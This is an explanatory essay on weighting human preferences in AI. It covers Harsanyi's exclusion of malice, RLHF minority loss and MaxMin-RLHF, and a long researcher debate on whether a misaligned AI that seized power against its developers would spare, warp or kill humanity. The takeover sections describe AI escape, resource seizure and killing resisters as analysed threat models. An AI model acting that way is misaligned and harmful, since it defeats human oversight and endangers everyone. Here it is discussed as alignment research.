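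### Harsanyi's exclusion of malice

The theorem gives a positive weight to Bob's whole value function, whatever it contains. If Bob would enjoy seeing Ann suffer, that counts in favour of her suffering. Harsanyi rejected this and edited people's preferences in two stages before adding them up.

Harsanyi first replaced the wishes people show with those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This would remove a hatred based on a false rumour, but a sadist would still be sadistic after learning the facts. He therefore also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards others, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige us to help him hurt another out of cruelty. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile wishes do not count towards what is good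 for society.

Giving zero weight to a wish is very different from giving zero weight to a person. A planner who follows Harsanyi ignores Bob's wish to see Ann suffer but still gives full weight to his health, his friendships and his taste for strawberries. If Bob himself had zero weight, an AI would take everything he owned as soon as anyone else could gain from it, just as the agent in the Bit Universe burnt the region it did not value.

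In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell sides with Harsanyi on sadism and thinks designers may cautiously tilt their machines against it, although his proposal for safe AI seems at first to leave no room for excluding sadistic preferences. The machine's only objective, as he restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is to maximise the realisation of human preferences. In the book, he writes Alice's utility as her own well-being plus Bob's well-being multiplied by a factor, which is positive if she cares about Bob and negative if she enjoys his misfortune.

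This formula shows how badly things can go without an exclusion. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other so much that each one's utility is their own well-being minus twice the other's.

| Outcome | Well-being of each | Utility of each | Sum of utilities | Sum without the malicious terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both thrive | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| Both are ruined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two people each want the other ruined more than they want to thrive themselves. An AI that adds up their utilities will ruin them both, and both prefer this to both thriving. The strong Pareto condition requires the same result. A planner can let them thrive only by overruling a unanimous preference, so anyone who adopts Harsanyi's exclusion of malicious preferences must apply the Pareto condition to preferences with the malice removed, not to the ones people actually have.

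Envy has the same mathematical form, as Russell points out. Suppose Alice's utility is her own well-being minus half the amount by which Bob is ahead of her. This equals 1.5 times her well-being minus 0.5 times his. If the designers only delete the term for Bob, Alice is left with 1.5 times her own well-being, so her envy gives her 50% more influence than a person without it. They would also have to rescale the remaining term to remove this advantage.

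### The judge, the mixed motive and the crowd

Excluding antisocial wishes requires someone to decide which wishes are antisocial. Suppose a worker wants his colleague's pay cut because she earns more than he does for the same job. He may be envious, or he may think the difference unfair, and he would vote for the cut in either case. Russell's principles make human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences, and here the behaviour is identical. Harsanyi had no general test for which wishes to exclude. He admired an earlier philosopher's distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests but admitted that it lacked a clear criterion. Without one, whoever controls the AI could call any inconvenient wish antisocial, and the wishes of unpopular minorities would be the easiest to label that way.

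A harmful wish can also contain a legitimate one. A woman who wants her attacker to suffer may mainly want to be safe from him, or want other people to acknowledge what he did. Ignoring her wish would mean ignoring these wishes too. Even a sadist's enjoyment may deserve some weight. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart disagreed with Harsanyi's approach and saw nothing bad in the pleasure itself, only in what it leads the sadist to do. An AI that took this view could give no weight to a sadist's wish for someone to suffer but still offer him a violent film, which would not harm that person.

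The same mixture complicates the training of AI systems. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, an AI might acquire spite from human preferences, and developers could reduce this risk with little effort by filtering out feedback that rewards spite. An AI without any spite might be easier for others to exploit, but the Center does not currently think this is reason enough to avoid the filtering.

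Someone who distrusts judges might prefer to count every wish, but give cruel ones a small weight and rely on the victims' much stronger wishes to outweigh them. This works with one sadist and one victim, but it can fail with a crowd. Suppose Ann would lose 1 unit of utility from a public humiliation and each spectator would gain 0.001. At full weight, the spectators' gains outweigh her loss once there are more than 1,000 of them. If cruel wishes count for only 1 per cent as much, it takes more than 100,000 spectators, and many online videos have audiences larger than that.

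In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes Russell as saying that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time", and this puts an upper limit on the weight the belief can have. But if each believer's wish gets any fixed positive weight in a sum over people, enough believers can outvote the victim. The victim wins every time only if the wish to kill her gets zero weight or she has a guaranteed floor that the sum cannot override. A rule that favours the worst-satisfied preference, such as a smooth minimum or a product, would make matters worse, because a cruel wish would gain influence by going unsatisfied.

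Armstrong's argument against zero weights relies on people rejecting the futures that would result. Hardly anyone except the sadist would reject a future without torture, so the argument gives little reason to assign the sadist's wish a nonzero weight. It applies much better to a harmless wish that only a few people have.

### How one reward model loses a minority

A standard training method can give a minority's preferences almost no weight, though developers seldom decide to ignore a minority. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a single reward model to all the annotators' choices between answers. The usual formula assumes that if answer A's reward is *d* points higher than answer B's, annotators choose A with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*).

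Suppose 80 of 100 annotators slightly prefer a long, chatty answer A, with a gap of 1 point. The other 20 badly need a short answer B, perhaps because they listen to it through a screen reader, and for them the gap is 10 points the other way. The formula then produces the following result:

1. The majority choose A about 73 per cent of the time, and the minority almost never do.
2. In the pooled data, A wins about 58.5 per cent of the comparisons.
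3. The reward that best fits this figure puts A ahead by 0.34 points.
4. A language model that maximises this reward gives everyone answer A every time.

The annotators' own gaps average 1.2 points in favour of B, so adding up utilities, as Harsanyi proposed, would have led to the short answer. The strength of the minority's preference disappears at the second step. An annotator with a gap of 10 points chooses B almost every time, but one with a gap of 5 would do nearly the same, and each choice counts only once however much the annotator cares.

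The usual penalty for departing from the original model leaves the minority, which had 20 per cent of the votes, a slightly larger share of the answers. If the model starts by giving A and B equally often, a penalty with a strength of 0.1 leaves it giving B about 3 per cent of the time. With a strength of 0.05, it gives B about once in a thousand answers, even though nobody set the minority's weight to zero.

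A person who has the same weight as everyone else can still lose every decision on a subject where she is outnumbered. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights for everyone from stronger assumptions than Harsanyi's, and uses a Pareto condition to make them positive. But if the 20 annotators cared no more than the other 80 did, a sum with equal weights would still choose A every time.

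### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave an early analysis of this problem and tested a remedy. They proved a lower bound on how much a single reward model must differ from a minority's own reward function. This bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive, and it is proportional to 1 minus the group's share of the population. That share-based factor is 0.8 for a fifth of the population and 0.99 for a hundredth, so among small groups the bound depends more on how unusual their preferences are than on their exact size.

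They then measured the effect by using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8 per cent of one group's choices and 70.4 per cent of the other's. When the first group was twice as large, the figures were 72.8 and 48.8 per cent, so the model did slightly worse than chance on a third of its annotators. When it was ten times as large, they were 71.6 and 42 per cent.

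The remedy has two stages. The first sorts annotators into groups whose membership isn't known in advance. The algorithm assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best explains her choices, refits each model to the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. With two groups, it had sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. The second stage trains the language model on the reward of whichever group it currently serves worst, so the training target can change from one step to the next.

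Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2, which they trained to write film reviews. An 80 per cent majority of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, while the new method made them both positive and short. The majority had no objection to short reviews, so even a single reward should have slightly favoured brevity wherever it did not reduce positivity. The reviews stayed long anyway, which suggests that the training process, as well as the averaging of preferences, disadvantaged the minority.

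They then trained Tulu2-7B, a larger model, on three pairs of groups. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

| Training | Pair 1: first / second group | Pair 2: first / second group | Pair 3: first / second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
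| Single reward, first group ten times larger | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With a ten-to-one majority, ordinary training left the minority worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups better than the original model, and the majority lost little or nothing compared with ordinary training. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe fitting its reward models to groups of equal size, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, and the gains over that row are smaller. They also tested only 50 prompts and used GPT-4 both to simulate the annotators and to judge the responses.

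Favouring the worst-served group requires a common scale for comparing rewards between groups, which the data do not provide. Annotators' choices show only the gaps between rewards, so adding 5 points to every reward in one group leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it could stop that group from ever counting as the worst served. The method also ignores group size. If a handful of annotators wanted the model to insult people, they could easily become the worst-served group, and developers would then train the model to please them. Developers who use this rule need an exclusion like Harsanyi's even more than those who add rewards up.

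Suppose a planner may go against a unanimous preference only when the loss is at most some small amount on the planner's own scale. Nascimento proves that the planner's value function then stays within half that amount of some weighted sum of the members' value functions. Strong Pareto guarantees that the weights are positive, but this relaxed version does not, and Nascimento needs a stricter condition to restore the guarantee. A developer who accepts small departures from unanimity can therefore let someone's weight fall to zero.

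Many conflicts between users are also avoidable. In the passage from *Human Compatible* that Gardels reprints, Russell imagines a machine that learns a separate model of each person's preferences, billions in all. A chatbot built like this could give short answers to the people who want them and long answers to everyone else. Separate models do not help when one action affects everybody, as a road plan does. Russell accepts that whoever decides, whether an AI or the United Nations, must then make trade-offs.

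### Whether preferences are the right thing to weigh

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to the whole approach. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a numerical score records the preference but not the reason. The worker's wish to see his colleague's pay cut gets the same score whether it comes from envy or a desire for fairness. Some values may also be *incommensurable*, meaning that a person has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Finally, expected utility theory requires only that preferences be consistent, so a sadist with consistent preferences meets its requirements.

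They also criticise how developers use annotators' judgments. An annotator who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying one standard, but developers often treat her choice as a statement of what she wants overall. Adding up many of these choices does not necessarily show what would be good for people or what they would find acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its social role. The people the system affects would negotiate and agree on those standards. An assistant could then have a duty not to help anyone humiliate Ann, however many people would enjoy watching. They also expect many systems with different standards, rather than one AI that weighs the preferences of all humanity.

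Defenders of weighting can reply that much of this criticism concerns a narrow idea of preference. Armstrong counts anything a person cares about, including her views on fairness and what kind of person to be, so his AI would weigh the worker's reason too. But the AI would still have to discover that reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong's own work with Sören Mindermann, which found that behaviour is hard to interpret even with a bias towards simple explanations. Such a bias cannot rule out the absurd theory that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

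Preferences can still be aggregated when people hold incommensurable values. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) extends Harsanyi's theorem to people who cannot rank every pair of options, by giving each person a set of value functions instead of one. Under the usual Pareto condition, each of the planner's own value functions is still a weighted sum of the members' functions. The paper adds the condition that if everyone declines to call one option at least as good as another, the planner must decline too. This stops the planner from ignoring any combination of the members' value functions. The drawback is that the planner, like the members, will sometimes be unable to rank two options.

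Standards for a role also conflict, so someone has to decide how much each one matters. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, had to weight the criteria they drew from Claude's constitution before they could train a model on them. Negotiation does not remove this difficulty. If a standard needs everyone's consent, a minority can block one that ignores its wishes, but someone can also block a standard out of malice. If it needs only the consent of reasonable people, the negotiators must first decide who is reasonable, which is the same problem Harsanyi left open.

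## An AI that gives human wishes a trillionth of its resources

Every scheme for weighing people's wishes works only if designers can build the chosen weights into the AI. An AI that took power against its developers' intentions might still have picked up a slight concern for people during training. Alignment researchers disagree about whether that slight concern would keep anyone alive.

The argument started in 2023 in the comments under an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the two researchers behind the Bit Universe. Soares argued that the wish for minds of every kind to flourish is a human value, and that an AI will not come to share it simply by being intelligent. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, didn't dispute this, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all for their raw materials.

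### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents already exist. He thinks humans have a small amount of it. People kill cows when that serves some other goal, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily tiny gain. He is confident that humanity would spend more than a millionth of its resources protecting weak agents of all kinds.

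Christiano put numbers on this in a comment on another Soares essay, *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a very faint preference for or against human survival would determine whether it did so.

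Christiano's main evidence that an AI might have such a preference is that humans, the only intelligent species we know of, have it. He also expected an AI's preferences to be messy, and the more separate preferences it has, the more chances there are that one of them is kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for appearing kind. Given these considerations, he thought the probability that an AI would have such a preference could be about 50 per cent or somewhat lower, but not near zero.

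The point about messy preferences depends on how independent the preferences are. If an AI has a million independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being kind, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. If training pushes them all in the same direction, a million give little more chance than a handful. Christiano himself found one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution stopped shaping humans before they were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it grows more capable. He agreed that enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it.

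### What a trillionth would buy

Earth intercepts about 450 trillionths of the Sun's output. An AI that controlled only the Sun and gave people a trillionth of its energy would therefore give them far less than they receive now. The table treats every star as a copy of the Sun.

| What the AI controls | A trillionth of it | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 380 terawatts | 0.22% |
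| A galaxy of 100 billion stars | A tenth of the Sun's output | 220 million times as much |
| A billion such galaxies | The output of 100 million Suns | 2 × 10¹⁷ times as much |

Even the first row isn't hopeless. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, and 380 terawatts is more than 400 times that, before any losses in producing food. But that much power would not keep the oceans from freezing. For an AI with a whole galaxy, Earth's sunlight is a negligible share of its resources, about 4.5 parts in a thousand billion billion.

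Leaving the Earth its sunlight might take more of the AI's resources than this if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. The collectors would have to leave a gap that moved with the Earth. A fixed shell would need an open ring along the Earth's whole orbit. That ring would take up about 43 millionths of the sphere, roughly 94,000 times the area of a moving gap.

But the AI would probably lose more through delay than through giving up sunlight. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, expects delay to account for most of the loss. An AI that built factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans, and sparing people would slow it down, probably by less than a month. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. As a rough guide, suppose the reachable universe would shrink to nothing over ten billion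 years at a steady rate. The AI would then lose about eight trillionths of it in a month, and giving up one trillionth would allow a delay of less than four days.

Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive only as *uploads*, digital copies of their brains running on computers, might take about a trillionth, and physical shelters would take an amount in between. A trillionth might therefore be too little to preserve a living planet but enough for people to survive in some form. Christiano similarly thought that no one would need to die if the AI gave human wishes a billionth of its resources.

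### Yudkowsky's $77

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so large. Earth receives the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that gives him no reason to do it.

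Spending at random wouldn't help either. Arnault would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases at $77 each, far fewer than the number of possible purchases. Yudkowsky concludes that the words "if he wanted to" matter much more than the size of the fortune.

This refutes the argument from the size of the solar system, but Christiano's argument is about whether an AI would want to spare people. He and Yudkowsky can agree that an AI with no concern at all for people, and no other reason to spare them, would leave them no sunlight.

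People could instead buy the sunlight, but only if Earth turned it into something the AI valued more than anything the AI could make from the same light. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything more efficiently, but Yudkowsky points out that this result assumes both countries keep their land and labour. It doesn't show that the stronger country gains more by trading than by taking the other's land.

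He also gives two reasons for expecting some AI to want all the sunlight. First, a company whose AI escaped and was content with one solar panel would consider it a failure and build another AI. Second, if an AI's goals have a hundred parts, more energy would probably always help it achieve at least one of them slightly better.

This is Christiano's point about messy preferences in reverse. An AI whose goals have more parts is more likely to have a kind goal, but also more likely to have an insatiable one, and it may have both. As in the earlier budget example, the AI would spend a small portion of its resources on a kind goal with steeply diminishing returns before spending the rest on the insatiable one. An insatiable goal is therefore fatal only if the AI's concern for people is absent, too weak or of the wrong kind.

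### Soares's doubt about the form of the concern

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubted that an AI would do it that way. It might grant people's wishes, for example, and only the most careful people would survive getting what they wished for. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences included letting the baby grow up.

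Soares was also unconvinced that humans show the kindness Christiano described. He said he might pay $5 if that would satisfy the preferences of every fish. But he would rather spend the $5 on satisfying them in a way that eventually taught the fish the meaning of friendship, because that fits better with his other values. However many resources an agent has, it may leave an easily satisfied wish unmet because it prefers to satisfy a similar one.

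*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives more examples. An AI that wanted free people to get what they want might do any of the following:

- grant every wish within a small energy budget, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction;
- satisfy people's spite and vengefulness along with their love;
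- hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years;
- count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them;
- upload everyone and leave them alone, so that the first to master the simulated world became its permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer these as predictions. They argue that an AI's other preferences would distort any slight concern for people. Just as humans who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, an AI that wanted to preserve humans might change them in ways it considered improvements.

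Christiano thought this made kindness look harder than it is. When some creatures hate the help they are given, ordinary people try something else. They respect the creatures' autonomy without first working out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that people with inconsistent preferences might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. Another participant answered that a helper who worries about this can leave the creatures alone.

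That is a good answer for a helper who counts non-interference as part of caring, but it still requires the AI to care about what people would object to, which is part of what Soares doubted. The exchange moved him a little, and he said it plausibly supported a chance of at least one in 1,000 that a misaligned AI would warp existing people instead of killing them.

Defining human wishes correctly doesn't require listing every desire. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that designers might one day point an AI at people and whatever those people are trying to do. They consider this possible in principle but far beyond current training methods.

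### Tiny wishes that harm, and kindness without favourites

One commenter asked why an AI that could acquire a trillionth's worth of kindness could not also acquire a trillionth's worth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering, or in arbitrary power. Christiano replied that training puts much less pressure on an AI to become spiteful than evolution put on humans, since spite would gain the AI nothing. The commenter suggested that spite might come from training several AIs against one another, or from a clumsy attempt to teach an AI justice.

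A wish that takes few resources is easier to act on, whether it is kind or harmful. If a trillionth of an AI's resources can keep everyone alive, a trillionth can also keep everyone miserable. Humans may spend more than a millionth of their resources on the interests of animals, but as another commenter noted, they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. What happens to people would depend on all of an AI's wishes about them, not only the kind ones.

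Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubted that concern for existing beings would survive careful thought. An AI might start out kind but conclude that people who happen to be alive have no better claim than the beings it could create in their place. He compared this to the way people stopped caring about gods in the sky because they came to think such gods weren't real, not because they became harsher.

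Christiano called this attitude impartial, and thought it rare outside utilitarianism. He did not believe that long reflection would lead humans to give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. Someone else argued that an AI with any kindness would avoid changes to itself that it could foresee would be horrifying. Habryka answered that the changes could horrify us without horrifying the AI. Nobody has watched a mind far more capable than a human revise its own values, so there is little evidence on either side. If Habryka is right, the AI could still give kindness a large weight and spend nothing on anyone now alive.

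### A share, a weight and a definition

Christiano described an agent's kindness as the share of its resources it would spend on weak agents, as the weight it puts on their preferences, and as the fraction of its internal parts that are kind. These three quantities can differ enormously.

A comment on Redwood Research's edition of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* describes a value function that would lead an AI to spare people but never give them a star. The AI loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for each star it gives to humans, and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself, so it always does better by keeping a star. But if it killed all eight billion people, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it gains from using 8 million stars. It would therefore give up any smaller number of stars to let them live.

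Eight million stars is 80 millionths of everything the AI could own if it can reach only one galaxy of 100 billion stars, but less than a tenth of a trillionth if it can reach a billion such galaxies. In the second case, on the earlier assumption about the shrinking universe, the AI would lose more than 800 million stars by waiting a month. It would therefore wait about seven hours and then go ahead, even though it cared about people as much as before. An AI that reserved a fixed trillionth of its resources for people would spend more on them as it grew richer.

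In a comment on Greenblatt's notes, one reader argued that caring slightly about something does not mean spending a little on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of her fruit budget on apples, unless she wants variety or gets tired of peaches. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He finds this kind of caring natural, but his critics thought it suited humans better than AI systems produced by reinforcement learning.

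Under that definition, an AI that cares slightly about human wishes will spend resources on them, but only because the definition includes the spending. Giving those wishes some weight does not guarantee any spending unless the AI's other wishes have diminishing returns or satisfying the human ones takes few enough resources. Correctly defining what people want does not guarantee any either, since an AI could understand their wishes perfectly and still prefer to use the resources for something else.

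The share guarantees only that the AI uses some resources, and with the wrong definition they might all go to the nematodes. Christiano's happy outcome needs a share large enough to achieve it and a definition good enough to direct those resources well. A positive weight is evidence for the share only if something about the AI turns weights into shares, for example if its kind parts had their own budgets that its other parts could not take.

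### How people could still die

Christiano never argued that a takeover would be safe. He put the chance that one would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, and thought these causes more likely than complete indifference:

- Powerful AIs might fight one another. A few days' lead makes almost no difference to what AIs as a whole can eventually own, but it could decide which of them wins. An AI at war might therefore seize what people need to live. He considered this the most likely cause.
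- A weaker AI might kill people during its takeover, by carrying out threats or because it had no other reliable way to stop them from resisting.
- An AI might have other wishes that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike people.

He added elsewhere that keeping people alive might take a surprising amount of resources, and that AIs that cared a little might fail to coordinate. Another commenter thought competition would be especially likely to eliminate a tiny concern for people. If AIs build successors and the ones best at gathering resources multiply, the habit of using even a little on people could disappear after many generations.

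Greenblatt made rough estimates based on similar considerations. He guessed there was an 85 per cent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either from its own preferences or because other civilisations might reward it for doing so. He gave about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would fail to save people from the AI's industrial expansion, for instance because the AI was impatient or never got round to such a minor goal. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people, he expected about half of humanity to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In a later comment he gave only about a 35 per cent chance that the AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend more than one part in ten billion of its resources on keeping people alive.

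In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as a by-product of industry. He estimates that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. Resistance would also mean that sparing people took more resources, because an AI would have to guard against the survivors. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares had raised the related danger that people who have built one superintelligence could build a rival to it. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could reduce the threat from humans to almost nothing using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A weaker AI that was still struggling to take control might not have enough resources to spare people safely.

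## A future that lacks one thing people value

An AI could keep everyone alive and share nearly all of humanity's values, yet still produce a future that most people would consider worthless. The best-known example, from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one superb experience and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach.

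A mind that doesn't get bored has no reason to stop replaying its best experience, because it values the thousandth replay as much as the first. If that experience is worth 100 points and the next best is worth 99, the mind loses at least one point whenever it chooses something else. Yudkowsky argues that an efficient agent explores only until further searching isn't worth the effort, and then keeps repeating the best thing it has found. This is his answer to the objection that any intelligent mind needs boredom because it learns by trying new things.

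He describes two more such minds. One feels that it has made discoveries, found love and helped a friend, but has done none of these things. The other makes real discoveries but is not conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky concludes that losing any one of several values, though not just any value, would make the future worthless. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important. He adds that if aliens had evolved just these three, people might want to befriend them. If so, an AI could perhaps get many other details wrong without ruining the future.

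### Sums and products

The argument about omitted attributes explains why a mind without boredom would drive novelty to its floor, but not why the result would be worthless. The recommender also drove two of its four attributes to their floors, yet the platform was still worth 14.14 out of a possible 20 because its value was a sum. Yudkowsky's example works only if people's values combine so that nothing can make up for the missing novelty.

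A product has this property. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. The next table uses equal weights to compare a product with an ordinary average and with the geometric average that Garrabrant favours.

| Factors | Average | Product | Geometric average |
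|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 1 and one at 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses the six factors in the last row to show that a future can score well on average across the factors and still lose almost all of its possible value. Raising the one bad factor from 0.03 to 1 would raise the product from 0.02 to 0.71.

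For a fixed number of factors, the product and the geometric average rank futures in the same order, but they differ in how much a flaw lowers a future's value. This difference matters when comparing gambles, which Moorhouse and MacAskill use to define amounts of value. They assign 0 to extinction and 1 to the *best feasible future*, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.35 if it is as good as a gamble with a 35 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 65 per cent chance of extinction. Dai used the same kind of trade-off when he compared a loss of value to an existential risk.

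Someone who values a future by the product of its factors must therefore prefer a 40 per cent chance of perfection and a 60 per cent chance of extinction to a guaranteed future with ten factors at 0.9. Under the geometric average, the chance of perfection would have to exceed 90 per cent. Most people would probably find the 40 per cent gamble reckless, which is a reason to doubt that many small flaws lower a future's value as much as the product implies. Under either rule, a future with any factor at zero has no value.

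Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplying the factors by drawing a comparison with individual lives. A person may have good relationships, physical health and plenty of money but suffer from severe depression. Her wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of someone for whom everything is going well. This is good evidence against simply adding the factors, but weaker evidence that one very bad factor cancels all the others, because few people would call her life worthless.

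A product of positive factors also cannot rate any future as worse than an empty one, because it can never fall below zero. Allowing negative factors creates new problems. If wellbeing is −0.9 and diversity is 0, their product is 0, and a universe of identical minds in agony counts as no worse than an empty one. If wellbeing and freedom are both −0.9, their product is 0.81, and a future of misery and slavery counts as very good. The product therefore makes sense only for comparing futures that are free of great suffering.

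### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, and *near-best*, or a *eutopia*, if it has at least 90 per cent. A moral view is *fussy* if, under it, mostly great futures are very unlikely, say less than 1 per cent, unless people seriously try to bring about whatever is best. The more likely such futures are under a view, the more *easygoing* it is.

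Which kind of view someone has can depend on how they combine values. Suppose a future has five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Compared with the best one in 10,000 futures under the same rule, about 62 per cent of futures are mostly great if a future's value is the average of its factors, but only about 0.6 per cent are if it is their product.

Views also differ on how much size matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, with no war and very little suffering among people, animals or artificial minds. An easygoing person might think that things could hardly get better. On a *linear* view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, so this utopia falls far short of what is possible because it uses only one of the 10²² or so stars that humanity could affect. About 20 billion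 galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

On a linear view, a civilisation that spread across the galaxies could still lose most of the available value if it created the wrong kind of happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best use of a given amount of matter and energy to be far better than almost all others, much as a few hours of ecstasy may be worth more than months of mild contentment.

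Linear views rank a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This unwelcome consequence is one reason to think that value is *bounded*, meaning that no amount of resources can raise it above a certain ceiling. A bounded view seems easy to satisfy, because a modest civilisation might already get close to the ceiling.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are still fussy. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can affect only a minute part of the total. Over such a small range, value rises in a nearly straight line, so the view is linear in practice. An easygoing view therefore has to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes.

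Even then, the result depends on how the view treats bad things. Suppose that good lives around *x* stars are worth *x*/(1 + *x*). A utopia around one star is then worth 0.5, and no number of stars can be worth more than 1. Suppose also that humanity creates good lives around all but one of 10²² stars, and that the people around the remaining star suffer as intensely as the others flourish.

If the view scores the good and the bad separately, the good is worth almost 1 and the bad −0.5, so the whole future is worth about 0.5, no more than the single utopia. If suffering counts four times as much as happiness, the low end of MacAskill's personal estimate, the total falls to about −1, far worse than extinction. A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the formula gives almost 1 and is easygoing. But it also implies, oddly, that if a million galaxies of misery exactly balance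 a million of happiness, adding one small utopia raises the total from 0 to 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong, because the few that their argument doesn't rule out are implausible. Their argument is not decisive, because fussy views also have consequences that are hard to accept. One implies that near-certain extinction is better than a happy solar system, and another implies that misery around a single star cancels half the value of everything else. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider only views that can rank every pair of futures, and people with incommensurable values may reject such views.

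### Small errors in an AI's values

Each of Yudkowsky's imagined minds lacks a value completely. In *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace doubts that an AI that learned its values from examples would leave one out like this. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on many faces will usually produce something that looks very much like a face, even if it isn't perfect. Grace expects learned values to be similarly imperfect, and much less dangerous than a list of values with one missing.

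She is right if the errors are small everywhere. Suppose an AI scores every possible future from 0 to 1 and is never wrong by more than 0.05. At worst, it overrates the future it picks by 0.05 and underrates the best one by 0.05, so picking the highest-scoring future loses at most 0.10. Disaster requires a large error somewhere, such as the agent's belief that a train crash was the best outcome.

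A commenter on Grace's essay thought that a maximiser would find exactly these errors in its model of human morality. The comparison with faces suggests why. A face generator is usually built to produce typical faces, whereas a maximiser searches for whatever its model scores highest, which may be nothing like the examples it learned from. Grace's analogy is therefore more reassuring about a quantilizer, or an AI in familiar situations, than about an AI free to rearrange the universe.

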